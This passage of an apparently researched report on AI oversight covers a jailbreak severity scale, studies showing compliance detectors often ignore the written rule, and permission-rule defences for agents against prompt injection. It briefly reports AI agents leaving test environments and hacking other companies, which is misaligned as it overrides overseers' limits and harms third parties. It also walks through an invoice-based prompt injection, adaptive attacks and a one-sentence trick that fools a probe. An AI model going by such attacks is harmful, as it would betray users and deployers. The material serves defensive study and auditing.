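The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The assessor may raise this level if it seems too low for the danger, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

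The Amazon bypass shows how much the rating depends on the first question. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of how easy the technique was to use or how many people knew about it.

The same bypass could score close to the top of the scale if a government tester tried the technique on other software and Fable 5 found serious flaws that no other public model could find. Capability gain would then be high, and so would breadth if the technique worked on many programs. Ease would be high if the technique needed only a simple prompt. Discoverability might be low because Amazon reported the technique privately, but a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets full marks. With the scale, the two sides would have known which experiment to run, which they did not know in June.

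The draft scale would not have provided a pass mark, because it doesn't make any level a reason to withhold or withdraw a model. Anthropic does promise to begin mitigation immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A regulator could add a limit, for example by forbidding release while any jailbreak at CJS-3 or above remains unfixed. But the scale rates only jailbreaks that someone has found, so a company that searched less would have fewer high scores to report. The regulator would therefore also have to set a minimum amount of independent testing.

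The baseline also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for measuring the harm that one jailbreak adds. But as a condition for release, it would let standards fall whenever a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, because jailbreaking any similar model would then add little harm.

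CNAS proposes four questions of its own, and Anthropic's scale omits the one about whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also while the model carries out long tasks by itself. Resilient Cyber raises a similar objection, that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's systems. It also compares the draft with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS, which does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw.

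It also matters who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, and says that companies listen to its findings but dispute the severity and decide alone how quickly to fix the problem. Under Anthropic's draft, they could still do both, but the severity would be expressed as a number. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the assessment, while Resilient Cyber prefers an industry body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

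In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. CAISI, under its new name, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, which appears in the scale as "capability gain."

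## Compliance detectors that are given the rule in writing

Some detectors receive the rule in writing together with each case, unlike Anthropic's classifiers, which do not use their written constitution when they run. The company can change the rule without retraining the detector, and an auditor can read the same text that the detector receives. But two studies from 2026 found that detectors commonly reach their verdicts without using the rule.

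### How the designs use a written rule

Guard models with fixed categories do not use a supplied rule. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a language model that Meta trained to sort messages into 14 kinds of harmful content, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters. A company can run it on data-protection cases, but the model's standard prompt has no place for a rule such as a retention limit.

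A policy-reading model takes the rule as part of its input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, free to download, that label content by reasoning from a policy the developer supplies, and the developer can read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, or where explainable labels matter more than speed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

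A company can also have a language model write the policy. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) use a model to extract security rules from a company's design documents, attach examples and turn the result into a prompt. Security engineers review the prompt, and another model then applies it to each request and answer. The best model found only 53% of the requirements that engineers had identified for a human-resources assistant, and 19% for a security tool. Yet the reviewers deployed both policies after minimal changes, so either the measure was too strict or people reading a policy seldom notice what it omits.

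GPT-4o classified 68 to 73% of cases correctly when it applied the prompts to sets of 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives together, so it does not measure how many forbidden requests got through.

An activation probe, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, scores the numbers that a language model computes internally. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a particularly cheap one. They ran about ten pairs of compliant and violating cases, each with its rule, through a model and averaged the activations of each group. If *m*₊ is the average for compliant cases and *m*₋ the average for violations, the probe's direction is

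*d* = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / ‖*m*₊ − *m*₋‖,

and the score of a new case with activations *a* is the product *a* · *d*. A higher score means that the case looks more like the compliant ones. The rule is in the text the model processes, but nothing in the formula ensures that it affects the score.

### A 90-day limit and a 500-day limit

If a company must delete customers' data within 90 days and a case file records that it kept some for 400, a detector should flag the case. If the limit were 500 days, the detector should let the same case pass. A detector that flags it under both limits has not applied the rule. It may have learned from other cases that keeping data for more than a year is usually a violation. Sadhu and colleagues describe a guard model that correctly flagged the 400-day case under the 90-day rule, but also flagged it when they removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

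A detector that gets both versions right may still not have applied the rule. It could have learned that generous limits usually go with compliance, without comparing the limit with the facts. To exclude this, an examiner can cross two rules with two sets of facts:

| Rule | Marketing data kept 400 days | Billing data kept 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete marketing data after 90 days, billing data after 500 | Violation | Compliant |
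| Delete marketing data after 500 days, billing data after 90 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each set of facts appears once with each answer, so neither alone helps a detector predict the answer. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both cases that share the same facts, so it always gets exactly two of the four right. A detector that guesses at random gets all four right one time in 16 (6.25%).

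### Removing the rule in twenty domains

Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on OmniCompliance, a collection of enforcement cases in 20 domains, including privacy, finance, education and the content policies of online platforms. Before the test, they deleted a field that gave each case's outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen compliant case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a detector can score well and still miss most violations at the threshold used in practice. The guard model Qwen3Guard scored 0.908 on these cases but caught only about a tenth of the violations at its default threshold.

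The probe scored 0.952 with the correct rule. The researchers then rebuilt it with the rule deleted, with the rules shuffled among cases, and with rules from a different domain. It scored 0.955 each time. When they kept the rule and deleted the facts, the score fell to 0.563.

This shows that the rule did not improve the probe's performance, but there was little room for it to do so on this benchmark. A model that only counts words scored 0.896 with the rule included and 0.931 without it. When the wording of the facts nearly gives away the answer, even a detector that can apply rules can score well without doing so. The researchers found this flaw in four of seven public compliance benchmarks, including one labeled by human experts. A vendor's high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that its product applies the customer's rules.

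To avoid this problem, they wrote 200 crossed sets like the one in the table above, 800 cases in all. A simple comparison of numbers determines the correct answer in each case.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard (fixed categories) | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Probes built on the enforcement cases | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.67 | 11% |
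| Latent Policy Guard (policy-reading) | 0.535 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step first | 0.849 | 74% |

The fixed-category guards could not have done well, because they never receive the rule in a form they can use. That does not explain the poor result of Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to judge cases under any policy a user supplies. Its AUROC on the enforcement cases had been 0.943, almost as high as the probe's.

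The last two rows of the table are for the same small language model, so the reasoning probably improved the result. The researchers ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt, and the 95% confidence interval is 59 to 85%. They also gave it more computing time than the others. It still failed about a quarter of the sets, on comparisons that a few lines of code would always get right once someone had entered the category and the number. The researchers did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers and might do better than the faster detectors.

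### Citing the right clause

Latent Policy Guard outputs the clause it classifies as violated, which seems to be what an auditor needs. Sadhu and colleagues tested it on 200 violations from the crossed sets, giving it the violated rule and four irrelevant ones each time. It flagged 182, a coverage of 91%, and in several versions of the test it identified the correct clause 91 to 95% of the time.

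They then replaced the violated rule with its permissive counterpart (for example, 500 days instead of 90) and changed nothing else. All 182 verdicts should have changed to safe, but only 7.1% did. The other 169 or so were now false positives. An auditor who tested the detector only on violations would have recorded good coverage and accurate citations.

Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5% of the verdicts, many more than replacing it with a rule that allowed the conduct did. Perhaps the detector responds to any clause on the same subject as the case, whether the clause allows or forbids the conduct. That would explain why it identifies the right clause so reliably but makes so little use of its content.

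The probe had a different weakness that makes it easier to evade. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case caused the probe to pass 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught, compared with only 3.4% for the word-counting model. The probe takes its reading at the last word of the text, so someone who controls the end of a document can strongly influence the score.

### Changing the rule and watching the verdict

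In October, the same team tested five general-purpose language models as compliance checkers in *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). They gave the models up to 200 cases from each of the same 20 domains and asked for a one-word verdict. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not", and counted how often the verdict changed.

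| Model | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule | Changed: deleted | Changed: swapped | Changed: negated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, adapted | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

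The four general-purpose models were about 90% accurate, but giving them the rule raised their accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Llama Guard did badly because it labeled nearly everything compliant when the researchers put the rule where its list of harm categories normally goes.

Models might recognise most of these violations without the rule, as a good lawyer could. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73 to 78% of the verdicts in them. The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when they need it to judge a case correctly.

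The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The researchers selected cases in which deleting the rule had already changed the verdict. Many of these were probably close calls, in which almost any change could alter the verdict. For Llama 3.3 70B, swapping the rule changed 73% of verdicts, but 72% would have differed by chance if the verdicts before and after the swap had been unrelated. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded its chance rate, with 78% of verdicts changed compared with 67% expected by chance.

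The study may also understate how sensitive models are to rules, because its standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule. If the 90-day limit came later in the text, the model never received it, and deleting the rule could not have removed it. Swapping in a rule on an unrelated subject also leaves the correct verdict unclear, whereas the crossed sets always have a definite answer. Sensitivity also varied with the material, as changing the rule altered 32% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on a set of contract questions, about four times the rate on the enforcement cases.

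When the researchers gave each model the full rule and told it to quote the most relevant clause before giving its verdict, no model improved significantly on the cases where the rule had seemed to make no difference. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

### A playbook with a record for each rule

Badhe and Tiwari (2026) argue in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* that official policies are often too general to settle hard cases, so a model that applies one has to guess. A ban on hate speech, for instance, may not specify how to treat a slur that members of a group use among themselves. Their system LEDGER leaves the official policy unchanged and adds a versioned playbook of about ten rules that are more specific.

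One language model writes the playbook from a few hundred labelled examples, and a cheaper one applies it. Each rule has a condition and an explicit statement of when it does not apply. Within each section of the policy, the model is supposed to check exceptions before violations, and it must cite the rule it used. The system then compares each verdict with what the policy alone would have produced, and counts four results for the cited rule:

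- Fixes: the policy alone was wrong and the new verdict is right.
- Preserved: both are right.
- Regressions: the policy alone was right and the new verdict is wrong.
- Misses: both are wrong.

In the hate-speech playbook, one rule allows profanity used for emphasis rather than to attack someone. It had 19 fixes, 23 preserved verdicts, 3 regressions and 2 misses. It was right in 42 of 47 cases (89%), and fixes made up 19 of its 22 fixes and regressions (86%). LEDGER locks a rule against further editing if both percentages are at least 80%, the rule has more fixes than regressions, and it does not increase false positives on posts about protected groups. LEDGER rewrites most of the other rules and removes those that are unused or harmful.

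This was the only one of the playbook's ten rules that qualified for locking. Another rule, on harsh complaints about migrants and other groups, was wrong in 33 of 63 cases but stayed in the playbook because it fixed more errors than it introduced. An auditor would have little reason to trust one rule more than the other after reading them, but could use the record of their results to decide which to examine.

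Badhe and Tiwari tested the playbooks on new examples from three public collections. In the table, a false positive is an item wrongly placed in the policy's most serious category. The rates for the first two tasks cover posts that mention protected groups but are not hate speech, including some that are offensive. The rates for contracts cover clauses that are not unfair in substance, including some with unfair procedural terms.

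| Task | Accuracy, policy alone | Accuracy with playbook | Fixes / regressions | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 60.2% | 68.6% | 79 / 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| Implied social bias | 73.1% | 80.0% | 49 / 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair contract terms | 75.1% | 85.7% | 46 / 9 | 19.2% → 9.8% |

False positives on implied bias rose from 2 to 5 out of 27 posts, which could be chance. But with the settings used, LEDGER penalises a playbook only if the false-positive rate rises by more than ten percentage points. A regulator concerned about discrimination might not accept that trade-off. When the researchers allowed no increase during training, the rate on new posts still rose to 14.8%, and accuracy reached only 75.4%.

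When the playbook was a flat list of rules written only to correct errors, it fixed 89 hate-speech verdicts but made 96 correct ones wrong. When a model repeatedly rewrote the whole list without keeping a record for each rule, accuracy was 68.4%, almost the same as LEDGER's, but with more false positives. The records are therefore useful mainly because they let people inspect and correct individual rules.

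The records have two weaknesses as audit evidence. The system compiles them from the examples it used to write the rules, so they probably make the rules look better than they are, and an auditor should recompute them on new cases. They also depend on the model's own report of which rule it used, and Latent Policy Guard shows that even a correct citation can be weak evidence of this. Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge that the citations do not prove what caused a verdict, but report that editing or removing a rule mainly changed verdicts that cited it. This is better evidence because it comes from changing the rule, but it shows only that the rule has an effect, not that the model applies its conditions correctly.

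### What an auditor may infer from a readable policy

As with Anthropic's constitution, an auditor can read the policy to find mistakes in its design. If the company logs the text it sends with each case, the auditor can also confirm which version was in force. But the detector may not follow the policy, so it needs as much testing as any other classifier.

This matters most when the law changes. Suppose a regulator shortens the retention limit from 90 days to 60. The company updates its policy, and an auditor confirms the new wording. A detector that ignores the rule will keep treating data kept for 75 days as it did before. Accuracy tests on last year's cases would not reveal this, because most of those violations probably exceeded both limits.

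An auditor could reveal this with crossed sets. They could write new ones from the company's actual policies, choose values on both sides of each limit, and run them through the system as deployed, with its usual prompt and threshold. A set should count as passed only if all four verdicts are right. If the system passes 60 random sets in a row, then by the rule of three the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on sets of that kind is below about 5%. This test is demanding, since a detector that passes 74% of sets, like the reasoning model, has only about a 3% chance of passing even twelve in a row.

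The auditor should also check that the whole rule and the whole case reach the detector. On one benchmark, Latent Policy Guard's AUROC fell from 0.913 with no policy to 0.681 with the correct one. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the policy text displacing the conversation from the detector's limited input.

Passing such tests would justify saying that the detector applies this kind of rule to ordinary cases. It would not show that the detector can handle documents worded to mislead it, so red-teaming would still be necessary. For a rule as simple as a retention limit, the company could also use the language model only to extract the type of data and the number of days from the file, and use ordinary code to compare them with the limit. An auditor could then check the comparison by reading the code and would only have to test the extraction.

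## AI agents: permission rules beside attack detectors

Ordinary code can also check the actions of an AI agent, a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a payment service. Suppose a company's agent reads invoices and pays them. An attacker sends an invoice containing an instruction in small print to pay €4,800 into the attacker's account. The model receives the user's request and the invoice as text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction. This attack is a prompt injection, and researchers call it indirect because the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

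One defence is a detector, often a learned classifier like those Anthropic uses against misuse, which checks the invoice for an attack. The other is a permission rule, which limits what the agent may do regardless of what it has read, much as a maximum order value limits a trading program. A rule against paying unknown accounts would stop the €4,800 payment even if the invoice had fooled the model.

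### CaMeL: a trusted plan and labelled data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan in the form of a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to pay Acme's March invoice, the plan might be:

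```
invoice = read_file("acme-march.pdf")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan. The hostile text reaches only the quarantined model, which can return an account and an amount but can't add a line to the plan. The attacker therefore can't make the agent email the customer list to a stranger, but can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns.

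CaMeL labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for payments could deny any call in which the account number came from an outside document.

That policy would also block honest invoices, because their account numbers come from outside documents too. The company could avoid this by having the plan take Acme's account number from its own supplier records and only the amount from the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule:

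**AG**(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means the condition holds at every point on every path through the plan. A tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the agent could not pay an amount it read from an invoice, so the user would have to type in every amount.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it starts, whereas CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of possible states, and a program called a model checker searches every path for a violation. This search can enforce the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some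 safe plans.

An auditor can read CaMeL's policies and test its interpreter, but can't read the plans in advance, because the model writes a new one for each request.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, without changing the agent. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can continue the task another way.

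In a simplified version of Progent's notation, the company could write its payment limit as

```
forbid pay when not (account in approved_accounts) or 5000 < amount
```

The company can make this a fixed rule that applies to every task. A language model then writes further rules for each task from the user's request. If the user wants a summary of the week's email, these rules should allow the agent to read email but not to pay anyone. The fixed rule should forbid bad payments rather than allow good ones, because when a fixed rule allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's own rules. The agent could then pay listed suppliers while summarising email.

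The language model can also propose new rules as the agent learns more, and an attacker's text may influence those proposals. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′, using a solver that can settle such logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. In the researchers' tests, 6% of updates needed approval, few enough for a person to realistically review.

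The comparison guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first policy was narrow enough or that the approver decides well. People also make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this as a remaining weakness even though Progent includes tools that check policies for errors.

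### What the payment limit stops and what it allows

As with the deposit rule, an auditor can determine the payment rule's logic with a few test payments around the limit and one to an unlisted account. The rule stops the payment to the attacker's account, but it would also stop a €50,000 payment to a genuine supplier.

The auditor then has to examine what the rule depends on. If the agent can edit the supplier list, an invoice announcing new bank details could lead it to add the attacker's account, and the rule would allow the payment. The agent may also be able to pay another way, such as by opening the bank's website in a browser. One of Progent's two installation methods does not cover tools built into the agent. The auditor could compare the company's bank statements with the log of checked calls, since any agent payment missing from the log must have bypassed the check.

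Rules that isolate an agent also depend on correct configuration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents from the two developers left their test environments and hacked other companies in 2026. Stanciuc also reports that the European Commission was assessing the developers' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month. An auditor who reads that a test agent has no internet access still has to check every connection.

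Even a correctly configured limit allows some harmful payments. Suppose a supplier whose account is on the list sends an invoice for €4,800 for goods it never delivered. The amount is below €5,000, so the rules allow the agent to pay. A detector would probably not help, because a false invoice need not contain any instruction to the agent. A second written rule requiring a matching order and delivery record would be a better control.

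The supplier could also send three false invoices for €4,000 each. Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so the payment service would have to keep the running total. If it blocked any payment that would take the day's total above €20,000, the company could lose at most that amount through this tool in a day, and only to listed accounts. A detector's error rate sets no such limit, because one missed instruction could empty the account.

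Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. Their example is a seller who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product to other valid choices. *guardscope* (2026) points to several more attacks that stay within an agent's authority, including one that extracts information from the system's refusals.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, restricts the AI agent in its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks and records any action outside those terms. Salaries and bank details never reach the agent, so hostile text can't make it reveal them. A false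 expense claim within the limits could still get through.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in material the agent reads. The benchmark scores the two tasks separately, because a defence could stop every attack by preventing the agent from doing anything.

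In tests by Shi and colleagues, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 1.0% against an agent with Progent. The two agents completed about the same number of the users' tasks. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had set Progent to approve every request for new permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and each new permission, no attack succeeded. Three learned detectors produced many false positives and false negatives. However, these attacks did not adapt to the defences.

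In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. Their program revises each attack over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions worked. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Defence | Method | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | Learned filter | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | Learned detector | 28.0% |
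| ProtectAI | Learned detector | 15.4% |
| Progent | Permission rules | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Permission rules and a learned judge | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, so an auditor who used only those would have found no failures. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, perhaps because DRIFT relies partly on a language model's judgement. They did not raise the rate against Progent. The 7.7% success rate against Progent is higher than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured, but they used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

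The detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the agent's task completion rate by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. Progent lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini, and from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues also found it the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models they tested. Their evidence is more direct, although four of the six researchers also developed ROPE, a competing defence in the comparison. Most of the models they tested were small and may write poor plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026)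 predicts that the loss in performance will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

A detector can also look good because the agent's model already resists attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no defence, only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded. An auditor should therefore ask for results with and without the detector.

Results also depend on how much of the task the user leaves to outside documents. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify everything, such as a change to a given address, from requests such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list", where a document determines the action. Adaptive attacks on agents with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% when a document determined the action. When a document is supposed to supply the instructions, the attacker's text can pass as ordinary data.

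The rate for Progent was at most 11% on both kinds of request. But when a document determined the action, Progent often gave the agent only tools for reading, so the agent could carry out neither the attacker's instruction nor much of the user's list. *ActGov* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 560 security tests in which agents often have to learn from outside content whom or what to act on. Permission rules are therefore better suited to narrow jobs like paying invoices than to an assistant that may have to do almost anything.

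### Official guidance in 2026

Singapore's framework comes from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government launched it in January 2026 as guidance that recommends measures. IMDA last updated it in June. The framework advises organisations to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits", for example by blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent in a prompt not to use it. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where a fixed rule can't easily define the risk, as with harmful content.

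IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including payments, and regular audits of whether that approval works. It suggests recording how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. An auditor could use these records to find reviewers who approve everything within seconds and may not be reading the requests.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They recommend hard constraints that agents can't override, alongside prompt-injection filters and machine-learning detectors. They want the people who design or operate a system, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

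The agencies illustrate the danger of broad permissions with a procurement agent that has access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The organisation had reviewed the permissions only when it deployed the agent. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, and they warn that an incomplete or outdated list of permitted actions can give an agent more access than intended.

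They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays invoices up to €5,000 without approval would probably not qualify, even with the supplier list.

Both documents recommend deterministic limits but do not require them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The six agencies describe their measures as recommended best practices. A company that protected its payment agent with only a detector would not breach either document, but an auditor could cite both when asking why the payment tool had no limit.

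## What an auditor can establish when the firm may adapt to the audit

The rule of three gives a likely upper bound on a control's failure rate, but only for the control the auditor tested. A firm can run one model during the audit and another afterwards, or give the auditor different answers than it gives customers. Computer scientists have worked out how much an audit can still prove about such a firm, mostly for tests of whether a model treats two groups equally. How much it can prove depends largely on how many different patterns of decisions the firm's model could produce.

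### When the choice of questions makes no difference

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that changes its model after the audit. The auditor can send inputs and see the decisions but can't inspect the model. The new model must make the same decision as the old one on every input the auditor sent, because otherwise the auditor could resend those inputs and expose the change.

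The auditor measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

*μ* = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B).

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 in group A and 700 in group B. The auditor asks about 10% of each group, and the lender approves half of both samples, so the measured gap in approval rates is zero. If the lender's model can produce any pattern of decisions, the lender could then approve everyone else in group A and refuse everyone else in group B. The approval rates would be 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 percentage points. The lender could also do the reverse, so the auditor's evidence is consistent with gaps anywhere from −90 to +90 points.

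Godinot and colleagues prove that for such a model the width of this range is always

2 − (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of groups A and B that the auditor asked about. Here it is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points. To narrow it to 10 points, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of each group.

When every pattern of decisions is possible, an auditor can't do better with cleverly chosen questions than with random ones. The proof uses the fact that the auditor learns nothing about other applicants from the answer about one. Outside the sample, the firm can always choose either of the two extreme patterns in the example. Only the number of questions about each group affects the range, and a random sample can include any number from each group.

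The same reasoning applies to missed cases. Suppose an auditor tests a bank's classifier on 50 of the month's 200 laundering deposits, and it catches all 50. The bank could then replace it with a classifier that also catches those 50 but misses the other 150.

A random sample of questions still gives a good estimate of how the model that answered them behaves, but the firm can switch to a different model after the audit. The auditor can guard against this by returning unannounced with new random questions, as long as the firm can't tell them from its customers' questions.

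No real model can produce every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues also tested how the problem grows with a model's capacity, or its ability to fit arbitrary answers, which they measured using random labels. They tested 500 settings of four types of model, from linear models to large collections of decision trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. When random audits covered 10% of the data, models with more capacity left the firm more room to change its behaviour. On the student and income data, that room came close to its maximum.

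The most accurate settings were mostly easy to audit, so an audit would usually work on an honest firm that chose its settings for accuracy. But a dishonest firm could choose the settings that were hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and data. Some of the hardest models to audit were decision trees, which consist entirely of if-then rules. A tree with enough branches can memorise its data, so a control written as rules is not necessarily easy to audit.

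### Finding a threshold in 20 questions

If a rule has a single threshold, an auditor can find it with few questions. Suppose an auditor knows that a bank flags every cash deposit at or above some whole-dollar threshold between $1 and $1,000,000. The auditor first asks whether the bank would flag a deposit of $500,000. If it would, the threshold is $500,000 or less, and if not, the threshold is higher. The auditor then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and each answer halves the possibilities. Twenty questions are always enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, which is more than the million possible thresholds.

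If the threshold is $10,000, the auditor will eventually be told that the bank flags $10,000 but not $9,999. The bank then can't move the threshold by even a dollar without contradicting one of those answers. If a model could treat each amount in any way, 20 questions would still leave its treatment of 999,980 amounts undetermined.

This works only if the auditor knows that the control is a single threshold. If the bank had secretly exempted deposits of exactly $73,500, the 20 questions would almost certainly miss it. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know what type of model a firm uses is in the same position as one auditing a model that can fit anything. The auditor can learn the type of rule by reading the code, then use a few tests to confirm how the running system behaves.

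A launderer can find the threshold with the same 20 questions. He could also deposit $1,000, then $2,000, and so on until the bank flags a deposit, and then start structuring. His search costs more than the auditor's because he has to make real deposits, and it works only if he can tell which ones the bank flagged.

### What publishing a rule costs

Publishing the threshold saves the launderer the search. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The first player publishes a classifier *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The second player has attributes *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He picks the *y* that maximises

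*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

The second player gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so he changes his attributes only if the change costs him less than 2. The first player wants the classifier to give the right answer about the second player's original attributes.

Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in the home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy books they won't read. Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, a place is worth $2,000 to each family, and a book costs $20. If the school requires 101 books, any family that already has at least two will buy the rest. If it requires 200, a family with 101 books will spend $1,980 to get in, while a family with 100 would have to spend $2,000 and so would gain nothing. The school now admits the families it wants, but those with 101 to 199 books have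 to buy books they don't want.

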